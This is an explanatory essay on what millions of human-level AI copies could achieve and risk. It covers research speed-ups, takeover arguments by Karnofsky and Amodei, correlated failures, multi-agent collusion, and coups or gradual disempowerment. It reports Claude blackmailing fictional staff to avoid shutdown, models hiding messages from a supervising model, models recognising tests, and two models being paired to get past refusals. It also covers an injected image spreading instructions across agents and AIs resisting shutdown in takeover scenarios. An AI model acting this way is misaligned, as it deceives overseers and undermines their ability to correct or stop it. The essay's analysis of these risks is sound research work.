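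The unit distance problem was one of those. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it. The conjecture had stood for 80 years, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the result. But people who believe a conjecture tend to look for a proof rather than a counterexample, so many ordinary mathematicians searching for one might also have succeeded.

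The Jacobian conjecture is more informative because we can estimate how hard a blind search would have been. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it using Anthropic's model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

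The new map sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with a brief calculation, but finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why brute force was highly unlikely to succeed. For a map of this kind to work, 1,329 quantities must all equal zero, but three general polynomials of the same size as those in the map have only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 each. Even a search limited to whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12 would have to cover about 10^503 maps, far too many for any feasible number of copies to search.

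So something must have guided the search. Tao shows that one can build the map from a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product usually has three roots, and any one of them could have come from the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. A person who had thought of starting there could have finished the work by hand. The counterexample is good evidence that AI can have ideas that experts had missed for decades, but not that experts could never have had them.

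Proving the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest candidate for something beyond human ability. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how irregularly prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that work on the proof language Lean endorsed it the next day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, adds that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

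A large group of people could write a proof this long if they knew what to write. One person writing 100 lines each working day would need about 700 years, but a thousand people could finish in nine months. It is harder to judge whether they could have come up with the ideas. In the account that MoveTheNeedle.news summarizes, Alpöge began in a simpler setting and then steered the search toward one that might let him combine two ideas, so at least part of the insight was human. Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

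The 167 years of human failure also matter less than they seem to. If the equivalent of 20 mathematicians had worked on the problem full-time since 1859, they would have spent about 6.7 million hours on it, which a million copies at human speed could match in a single working day. The copies couldn't build on each other's results as patiently as generations of mathematicians could, but if they still failed after a month, that would be much better evidence of a real barrier than the human failure was.

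Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was fast near the end. The hypothesis says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. An earlier attempt by Claude, which used decades of research by mathematicians, did not prove this, but Anthropic reported that it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. In October, AI proved a weaker version, and the full proof followed a month later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof of the weaker version. This rapid progress is consistent with a rise in ability, but also with more attempts, more computing and better guidance from people.

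### Better at the same tasks, or able to do more of them?

Outside mathematics, even perfect thinking might do little if it covered only part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI taking over tasks that only people could do usually matters more than AI getting better at tasks that machines already perform.

In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, and the least productive ones limit total output. If two tasks are equally important and one becomes infinitely productive, their combined output only doubles in his main example. He bases the strength of these bottlenecks partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, though that study measured differences between people, not machines.

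Laboratories now spend about two-thirds of their budgets on people and one-third on machines and other inputs. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, the speed of research could rise to at most:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of budget spent on people × share of their tasks that they still do)²

If people still do all their present tasks, removing the machine tasks makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then spend the money it saves on more people for the other tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5 and a total speedup of 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25.

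The next table gives the speed-up for different combinations, assuming that machines do half of all research tasks at the start:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times as good | 100 times as good | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

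Machines that are only ten times as good but take over 90% of people's tasks speed up research far more than infinitely good machines that take over a quarter of them. A very large gain requires both taking over most tasks and doing them better, since taking over 90% of the tasks without doing them any better only doubles the speed. The figures depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. With weaker bottlenecks that Jones also considers, the maximum in the last row rises from 225 to 3,375.

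AI also does only some of the work that machines do in research. If microscopes, telescopes, buildings and the like account for half of that work, infinitely good AI that takes over no new tasks speeds up research by only 44%. Jones mentions that a computer can solve in a minute a statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy a million times faster.

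In the model, cost and productivity are interchangeable, so a machine that does ten times as much work has the same effect as one that costs a tenth as much. Cheaper copies of a human-level AI could therefore produce much of the gain from left to right in the table. The gain from top to bottom requires AI that can do new kinds of tasks, which cheaper copies of the same system could not do.

But most of that second gain doesn't require superhuman ability. AI at the level of top experts could by definition do the thinking in nearly every research job. People would be left mainly with physical tasks and those that laws or customs reserve for them. Robots and legal changes would help with these tasks, and a smarter AI would help if it could make them unnecessary, perhaps by simulating a cell so accurately that nobody had to grow one.

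Jones assumes that people can do every research task, so the model leaves out tasks that neither people nor machines can do today. If a field depends on such tasks, superhuman AI could matter much more than the table implies.

### Which benefits need more than numbers?

For routine services, such as bookkeeping and customer support, AI at the level of a competent worker is enough almost by definition. The ability of a top expert would help with unusual cases, but anything beyond that would add very little.

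Wide search suits the discovery of new materials, because chemists can combine the elements in an enormous number of ways. Jones cites GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials that people might find hard or costly to discover. Copies can examine candidates in parallel, but someone still has to make and test the promising ones. A better theory of materials would reduce the number of tests needed.

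Slowing aging is the hardest case to judge. Amodei suggests that AI-assisted biology might double the human lifespan, and notes that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But a trial that measures how long people live could take decades. The most useful discovery might be a reliable early sign that a treatment is slowing aging, which would let researchers test many treatments in a few years. Many copies of an AI as capable as a top human expert might find one, but nobody knows whether finding it would require greater intelligence.

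| Benefit | Would large numbers of human-level AIs be enough? | What higher intelligence might add |
|---|---|---|
| Routine services | Yes, even at the level of a competent worker | Very little |
| Drug development | Largely, at top-expert level, though trials would still take time | Stronger drugs, which need smaller trials |
| Materials | Probably for finding candidates; making and testing them takes equipment | Theories that reduce the number of tests |
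| Mathematics | For many open problems; uncertain for the hardest | Ideas that people would not find in practice |
| Slowing aging | Unknown, because much of the data is missing | A quicker way to tell whether a treatment works |

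## Could human-level AIs overpower people by numbers alone?

A workforce of a few hundred million AIs could also be a rival to humanity. Most warnings of an AI takeover are about systems far more intelligent than people, but some researchers think that AIs of ordinary human ability could take over if enough copies acted together. If so, a limit on how capable each AI is would not by itself prevent a takeover.

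### Karnofsky's argument

The best-known version is the Cold Takes essay in which Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies a developer could run. By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument has four premises:

1. Population: the computers that train the first human-level AI can run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.
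2. Ability: each copy can do roughly what a person can do from a computer, perhaps as well as a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader.
3. Resources: the copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Their number may reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.
4. Aim: AIs around the world want to take control from people, and they work together to do it.

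If all four premises are true, people face an opponent with similar numbers, similar skills and its own wealth. None requires superhuman ability. Copying a file takes no intelligence, human engineers already make AI cheaper to run, and people already act together in armies and political movements.

Bostrom's better-known scenario relies on what he calls cognitive superpowers, such as making plans that no person could think of. Karnofsky takes that possibility seriously but finds it hard to know what a much smarter mind could do. In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He has the most capable humans in mind, though. A population of AIs no more capable than the median worker would find it harder to make money or develop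 weapons.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise and leaves AIs' motives for attacking to other essays. His argument is about what a hostile AI population could do, and he doesn't estimate how likely such a population is.

### A new country on the map

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a similar danger from the viewpoint of a national security adviser. In its scenario, a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears, and it can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would call this perhaps the most serious threat the nation had ever faced. He thinks the new country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to.

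At ten times human speed, 50 million people do as much thinking as 500 million, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. But Amodei's geniuses are also much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and he does not expect AI to stop at the human level. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI may be "more capable than everyone" within one or two years. Without the extra ability and speed, the new country would have about as many people as South Korea, and its size alone would not alarm any adviser. Amodei's comparison is therefore weaker evidence that numbers are enough than Karnofsky's argument is.

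The comparison may also make the copies seem more united than they would be. Unlike a country, which has a government, an army and its own territory, the copies would work for thousands of different customers, on chips that other people own.

### Do copies with the same weights share an aim?

Two law firms could use copies of the same model on opposite sides of a case, and each copy would try to win. Whether those copies would join forces against people depends on the goals they learned in training. If the model's goal is for the world to be a certain way, all its copies share that goal. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies are rivals for the same chips. If each copy's goal is only to finish the job it has been given, copies with different jobs have different goals.

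*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a world of the last kind. Some AIs make films, some direct traffic and some try to make Walmart more profitable. The Walmart AI plans ahead and studies the market, but it doesn't try to control the world for Walmart's sake, because it only behaves like someone with that job. Grace contrasts this with a system that pursues one goal by every available means, which would have a reason to seize almost any resource. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules over those who advance the company in unforeseen ways, so developers have some incentive to build the safer kind of AI. She presents this as a gap in the usual argument for AI risk that someone may be able to fill.

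Amodei also doubts that AIs will pursue a single goal. His company's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. But he expects some of their strange behavior to be persistent and destructive. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Other companies' models often did the same. These results are good evidence that AIs don't always do what their developers want, but much weaker evidence for Karnofsky's fourth premise, which requires a vast number of copies to pursue one plan together.

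Sharing the same weights doesn't guarantee that copies share an aim, but it does make it more likely that either all of them or none of them will be hostile. Suppose each newly trained model has a 1% chance of turning out hostile to people. If the world's copies are divided equally among 1,000 models that fail independently, about ten models will be hostile, and their copies will make up about 1% of the AI population. If every copy comes from one model, there is a 99% chance that none is hostile and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number of hostile copies is the same, but people could face a united AI population only in the second case.

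Real models would fall in between. Amodei points out that the whole industry uses similar training methods, which could fail in the same way everywhere, and that most systems may derive from a very small number of base models. But a hostile tendency might appear only in certain situations, so few copies would act on it at any one time. Copies that learned from different work would also become less alike.

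Hostile copies would still have to coordinate. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of at most four copies often lost more from working together than they gained. Millions of copies would need much better organization, though they might be able to predict one another's actions more easily than strangers could.

### Who controls the money and the chips?

If 300 million copies each did $100,000 worth of work a year, they would bring in $30 trillion for the companies that ran them, roughly the output of the United States. Competition among so many new workers would lower the price of their work, though, and some of the most valuable work would take years to pay off, because a new drug or power station has to pass tests and find buyers. Since the companies would receive the money, Karnofsky's third premise would be true of them long before it was true of the AIs.

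The AIs would control wealth only if people let them, for example by having them manage companies and investments. Karnofsky expects people to do this because it will be profitable. He also expects AIs to operate many robots and perhaps weapons, which is part of his answer to the objection that AIs have no bodies. Amodei gives a similar answer and adds that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

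People would also start with physical control of the hardware. In the earlier example, a million chips did the work of 53 million people, about the population of Amodei's country. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the million chips need 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Their owner could shut them all down by cutting the power.

Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he isn't much reassured. He thinks a large population of AIs could probably protect itself from being shut down, especially if AIs all over the world cooperated. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

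This reply is more convincing for a later stage than an early one. While the copies are new and run at a few sites, shutting them down costs their owner some revenue. Once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on them, a shutdown could kill people, and officials would want to be very sure of the danger before they acted. Rivalry between states would make them more reluctant still, since a government that shut down its AIs might fall behind one that didn't. A government might also put its data centers underground with their own power supply to protect them from foreign attack, which would make the AIs harder for anyone else to stop.

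A capability ceiling would not prevent this dependence and might even encourage it, because people would probably trust AIs more if they believed none was smarter than a human expert.

### Could other copies defend people?

Large numbers of AIs would protect people if most of them were on people's side, an outcome Karnofsky describes in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. Many people today would do harm, but law-abiding people outnumber them and mostly keep them in check. Safe AIs could do the same to dangerous ones. They could also work on making AI safer, and Karnofsky thinks they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research on the problem in a few months. He dislikes relying on this because the work of making AI trustworthy would fall to systems that people don't yet trust.

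In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky rejected the idea that a balance of power between different companies' AIs would keep people safe. The two positions are consistent because the essay assumes the AIs all side with each other against people. A balance of power works only if the dangerous AIs are a minority, which again depends on how independently of each other the world's models fail.

A capability ceiling would strengthen this defense by preventing a single hostile system from becoming so much more capable than the others that their numbers no longer mattered. The hostile copies could be no better than the best defenders, so having 99 defenders for each of them would help. People would also decide how many copies of each model to run, at least while they controlled the chips. For example, a government could require that no single model run on more than a fifth of the chips.

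Numbers are less useful where attack is easier than defense, as Amodei warns. If a million hostile copies each make one attempt to cause harm and the defenders stop 99.99% of them, a hundred still succeed. Banks could survive a hundred thefts, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

### Did small groups really conquer large empires?

In a few famous historical cases, a small force seems to have beaten a far larger population. Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, used three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, each with a few hundred Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized ports around the Indian Ocean that gave Portugal control of much of the ocean's trade.

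In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says the conquistadors' advantages were real but far from godlike. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. From their equipment alone, he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times as large. He explains this by arguing that conquest is largely diplomacy, in which a small force wins one battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next.

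Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. If he is right, hostile AIs would need far smaller numbers than those in Karnofsky's first premise. But the same examples also suggest that numbers are less decisive in general. The Aztecs lost despite a huge advantage in numbers, so a large AI population could also lose to people who were better organized or who controlled something it needed.

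Historians dispute how small the conquering force was. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood". The city-state of Tlaxcallan, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and local knowledge. Carballo thinks the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The historian Matthew Restall takes a similar view. Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

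According to one figure in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, or 49 allies for every Spaniard. Counting them reduces the ratio from 10,000 to one to 200 to one. Even that ratio overstates the Spaniards' achievement, because it compares an army with a whole population, most of whom never fought.

European diseases also killed a large part of the population in the Americas. If an empire's strength is proportional to its population, losing even 90% of its people makes it only ten times weaker, which would not explain the conquests. But an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders could do far more damage. Disease cannot explain Afonso's success in Asia, though he had better support from home than the others and was capturing ports rather than whole empires.

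The examples are also a biased sample, because Kokotajlo chose conquerors who won. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Even Cortés nearly lost his whole force several times.

Kokotajlo says that reading more history has not changed his overall opinion, and the allies do fit his claim that conquest is largely diplomacy. But they change the lesson for AI, because the small group of outsiders took charge by joining one side of an existing war rather than by defeating a united population. Carballo adds that the Tlaxcaltecs were used to victorious powers that collected taxes and otherwise left cities to govern themselves. They expected the same of Spain, which was building an empire that it would rule directly. The closest modern equivalent might be a government that relied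 on AIs to defeat a rival and assumed it would still be in control afterwards.

### Is human-level AI safer because people can test it?

One argument for stopping at the human level is that people can examine such a system before they depend on it. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* develops this argument in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The essay, which a European AI Office employee wrote in a personal capacity, argues that this is too strong.

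One AI about as smart as the author's friends, running at normal speed, could not take over the world or even get past a large company's security. People could therefore study it, give it tasks lasting months, and retrain it when it misbehaved. If they then ran billions of copies at 100 times human speed, the copies together would probably surpass humanity in science, industry and war. Together they would meet the book's definition of a superintelligence, even though each would be a copy of a system people had already tested.

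The author thinks such a population would probably not kill everyone if it took some precautions. It could shut down every copy after a fixed time, so that none drifted too far from the tested original, and newer copies could watch older ones. Copies could also process their inputs in slightly different ways, so that whatever made one misbehave would not affect them all. The author accepts that trying this would be deeply irresponsible and could cause human extinction, and claims only that the chance of failure is below 90%. Billions of copies at that speed would need far more computing power than exists today.

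A comment on the essay replies that one human-level system is very different from a civilization of them. The civilization might, for example, do what humans may be about to do and build a much more powerful AI that did want to harm people. Tests on a single copy would reveal little about this risk.

Large numbers of copies make testing harder even for individual behavior. If a copy does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it. But 100 million copies doing ten tasks a day each would do it about 1,000 times a day. Tests may also be misleading. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested.

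Human-level systems should still be easier to test than superintelligent ones, because experts can understand most of what they do. People could also test groups of copies, starting with a thousand working together, then a hundred thousand, and check for new problems each time. But if the number of copies grew 45-fold a year, it would go from a thousand to 100 million in about three years, leaving little time to learn from each stage unless someone slowed the growth.

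## What else can go wrong when copies number in the millions?

A large AI population could do great harm even if no copy tried to gain power. Millions of copies might all make the same mistake, or together cause a disaster even though each did its own job well. A few people might use an obedient AI workforce to take over a country. And if governments and companies no longer needed people's work, they might gradually stop serving people.

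### The same mistake everywhere

In a correlated failure, many copies make the same mistake at once because they share weights and training. A second opinion from a copy therefore adds little, as do extra votes from copies. Suppose two doctors at a hospital examine every scan, and each independently misses 1% of tumors. Out of every million tumors, 100 will be missed by both doctors. If the hospital replaces them with two copies of a model that always misses the same 1%, both copies will miss 10,000.

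Different models also share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would have produced agreement a third of the time. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models agreed 42% of the time when wrong, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

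Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. But a hospital that wants a second opinion needs to know how often its models make the same mistakes, whatever the reason. Copies of a single model would presumably share even more mistakes than these different models did.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for AI to supervise AI. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

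They also simulated up to 20 companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every company would reject the same people. The total number of people hired might not change, and Peng and Garg, who both worked on the study, had argued in 2024 that applicants might even gain on average, because those with several offers could choose among them. But people whom every company rejected for the same bad reason would still be harmed.

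Attackers can also do more damage with a flaw that many agents share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they passed it to one another in routine exchanges. If the number of affected agents doubles with every round of messages, it grows from one to about a million in 20 rounds.

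On the other hand, shared weights make repairs quick. A developer who finds the fault can correct one file and replace every copy, whereas nobody can retrain a million doctors overnight. Correlated failure is therefore most dangerous where people are slow to notice a mistake or can't undo it. Releasing each new version to a few users first also helps, because a new flaw reaches only some copies.

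### When agents deal with each other

Agents that work well alone may still cause problems together. Hammond and colleagues use the term miscoordination for cases where agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In one experiment, they trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, following an Indian rule. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Copies with identical training are less likely to clash in this way, so shared weights can also be an advantage.

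Conflict arises between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues report a test in which 15 language models had to share fish stocks, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models avoided using up the resource in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, groups of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time over many generations of agents, while groups of Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. These were older models, but the difference suggests training can make agents much better at sharing.

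Some services work only because people have limited time. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town, then cancel all but one when its owner had decided where to eat. In a town with 1,000 tables, 200 diners holding five tables each would book every table and leave four-fifths of them empty. If millions of assistants moved their owners' savings to whichever bank paid the most interest that morning, sound banks could run out of cash. An assistant no more able than a human secretary could cause either problem. Restaurants could solve theirs by charging a deposit, but somebody has to find such problems before they become serious.

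Agents can also cooperate when they should be competing. After German gas stations began to use pricing programs widely in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. The programs, though far simpler than today's AI, had apparently learned that keeping prices high was more profitable than undercutting each other.

More capable agents may also be better at hiding their cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe tests in which one model had to send another a secret message without being caught by a supervising model of equal ability. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time.

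### Faster than people can react

High speed makes all these problems harder to stop. Suppose two programs set the price of the same book. One always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other charges 25% more, perhaps because its owner has a better reputation. Each round raises the price by about 24%, so a $100 book costs more than $1 million after 44 rounds. The owners have six weeks to notice if the programs change their prices once a day, but less than a minute if they change them every second. Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two simple pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.

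The best-known precedent is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to the official investigation, one investor's program was selling a large number of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. The program sold faster when recent trading volume was higher, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading, and the stock market regained most of its losses within about half an hour.

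Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found the high-speed programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. None of the programs was intelligent by human standards, and each did roughly what its owner wanted. A limit on the programs' capabilities would have made no difference, but a pause in trading, too short for a person to read a warning message, helped end the fall in prices.

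The crash also gives some reason for optimism, because it did little lasting damage and exchanges can halt trading automatically. But an army under attack can't stop for five seconds while its software stabilizes. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even when peaceful options were available. Keeping a person in charge of such decisions helps only if that person has time to think.

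### Abilities that no single agent has

A network of agents may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI able to do everything people routinely do may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents, and that superintelligence could later emerge the same way. Each agent would hand off the parts of a job that other agents do better.

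A network pieced together from many agents might cross an important capability threshold without anyone noticing, because developers mostly test one system at a time and the network has no release date. A better program for assigning tasks could also suddenly raise the network's ability, even if each agent's ability were capped.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that is good evidence that AI models can be safe individually but dangerous in combination. The task was to write code with security flaws. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but normally refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards would comply but was less capable. Alone, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the task and gave each model the parts it could do and would not refuse, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

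The two models succeeded because they were different. Identical copies have the same skills and safeguards, and in experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams of them did no better on average than a single agent. A patchwork of copies would have to get its variety from the different tools, information and permissions their owners gave them, so these would matter more than the number of copies.

Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks. People can watch and regulate the messages and payments between agents, whereas the inner workings of a single powerful system are hard to understand. They recommend tying every agent to a legally responsible owner, keeping records that nobody can alter, and automatically pausing activity that looks abnormal. They also want to separate markets for agents from the open internet and the real financial system, with controlled connections between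 them.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that, on the present course, a vast economy of agents will emerge by accident, probably with few barriers between it and the human economy. Strictly separating the two would remove much of the agents' value, which comes mainly from their ability to act in the real world.

### A workforce that never refuses

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. When hard-line Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament.

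An AI workforce could remove this obstacle to a coup. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. Assigning one AI copy to every resident would take 16 million copies. By Li and Bye's lowest estimate, the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about twice that many agents on the leading models. An AI as capable as a competent clerk could read messages and note who meets whom.

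The danger here is that AIs obey too well, unlike in Karnofsky's argument, where they disobey. Making AI more reliable would not help by itself, and might make a coup easier. Plotters in an ordinary army have to win over many officers, any of whom might expose them. But if one model ran most of a country's drones and offices, a few people with access to its training could secretly make it loyal to themselves, and every copy would share that loyalty.

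No AI workforce has yet been able to replace an army, so the evidence comes from human coups. Armies will also need soldiers for most physical work until robots can do it. Once AIs can do that work, developers could train them to refuse illegal orders. Governments could buy from several suppliers and require many people to approve any change to a military model. But it isn't always obvious which orders are illegal. After a disputed election, for example, both sides might claim to be the lawful government.

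The plotters would also risk leaving nobody in control of the AIs, because they would have to trust the AIs with enormous power while having few people left to keep them in check.

### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose their influence without any plot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence governments and companies in two ways. They do it deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second kind is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

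If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government might start to resemble those that live mainly on oil or similar income. Such a government doesn't have to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and their investment in schools contributed to democracy two generations later.

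Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They also doubt that governments, markets and culture would keep each other in check, since each would face the same pressure to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and rich AI companies could lobby for weaker rules.

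People might still live well for a long time. In the milder version of this future, they grow richer but have less and less say in how their society develops. In the extreme version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A capability ceiling would be such an interruption. But most of the mechanism requires AI only to match the people it replaces. If AI stopped improving at that level, falling costs and growing numbers of copies could still push people out of one job after another.

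The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil was found. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. But those democracies still depend on younger workers, many of whom care about their parents. There has not yet been a country where almost nobody's work is needed, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen in one.

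AI could also give citizens more influence by explaining a proposed law or representing thousands of them in a negotiation, but they would then depend on whoever supplied the AI.

### What should a limit apply to?

A capability ceiling would most reduce hazards that grow with ability, such as secret cooperation between agents. It would reduce other hazards much less, and could make correlated failure worse if testing were so expensive that only two or three models were approved.

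| Hazard | Effect of a ceiling at top-expert level | More direct limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Little, or harmful if fewer models remain | A maximum share of important work for each model |
| Fast chain reactions | Little | Automatic pauses and charges for each action |
| Collusion and patchwork abilities | Some, because less capable agents are worse at hiding messages | Tests of whole groups and limits on contact between agents |
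| Seizure of power | Little, because ordinary ability is enough | A maximum number of copies under one person's or company's control |
| Gradual loss of influence | Little, because copies can already do most people's work | Wider ownership of AI, or a cap on the total number of copies |

Limits on speed can have only small downsides if they apply just to certain actions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on dealings between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 1,000 messages a day would pay $1, while one that floods a market with 10 million would pay $10,000. A general limit on how fast copies may think would have much larger downsides because it would also slow down research.

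Limits on concentration would have to apply to both models and their owners. If no model could do more than a fifth of a country's important work, one company could still run five models and control all of it. Even if five companies each ran a different model, the models might make many of the same mistakes, so regulators would also have to measure how much those mistakes overlap.

The best argument for limiting the number of copies is that people need time to keep up. Suppose 100 million copies each make ten important decisions a day, and one person can check 200 a day. Checking even 1% of the decisions would take 50,000 people. If the number of copies grew 45-fold in a year, checking the same share would then take more than 2 million. AI could do some of the checking, but it would miss some of the mistakes that it and the copies both tend to make.

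A cap on the number of copies could also keep institutions dependent on people. The United States has about 170 million workers, so if its employers could use only 10 million copies working at human pace, they would still need most of their staff. But the country would give up most of the growth that a large AI workforce could bring, and it would have a strong reason to cheat if a rival had no such cap.

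Spreading ownership would sacrifice less. If every citizen owned a share of the AI workforce and paid tax on the income, the government would again get its money from its citizens. But the shares would keep their value only as long as the government was willing to protect them, and it would no longer need their owners' work.

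## Can AI be held at the human level while its numbers grow?

Few of these limits would matter much if the capability ceiling did not hold. Regulators would need a measurable threshold and a way to stop copies below it from building systems above it. Current proposals set very different thresholds and barely address how many copies anyone may run.

### Where proposals draw the line

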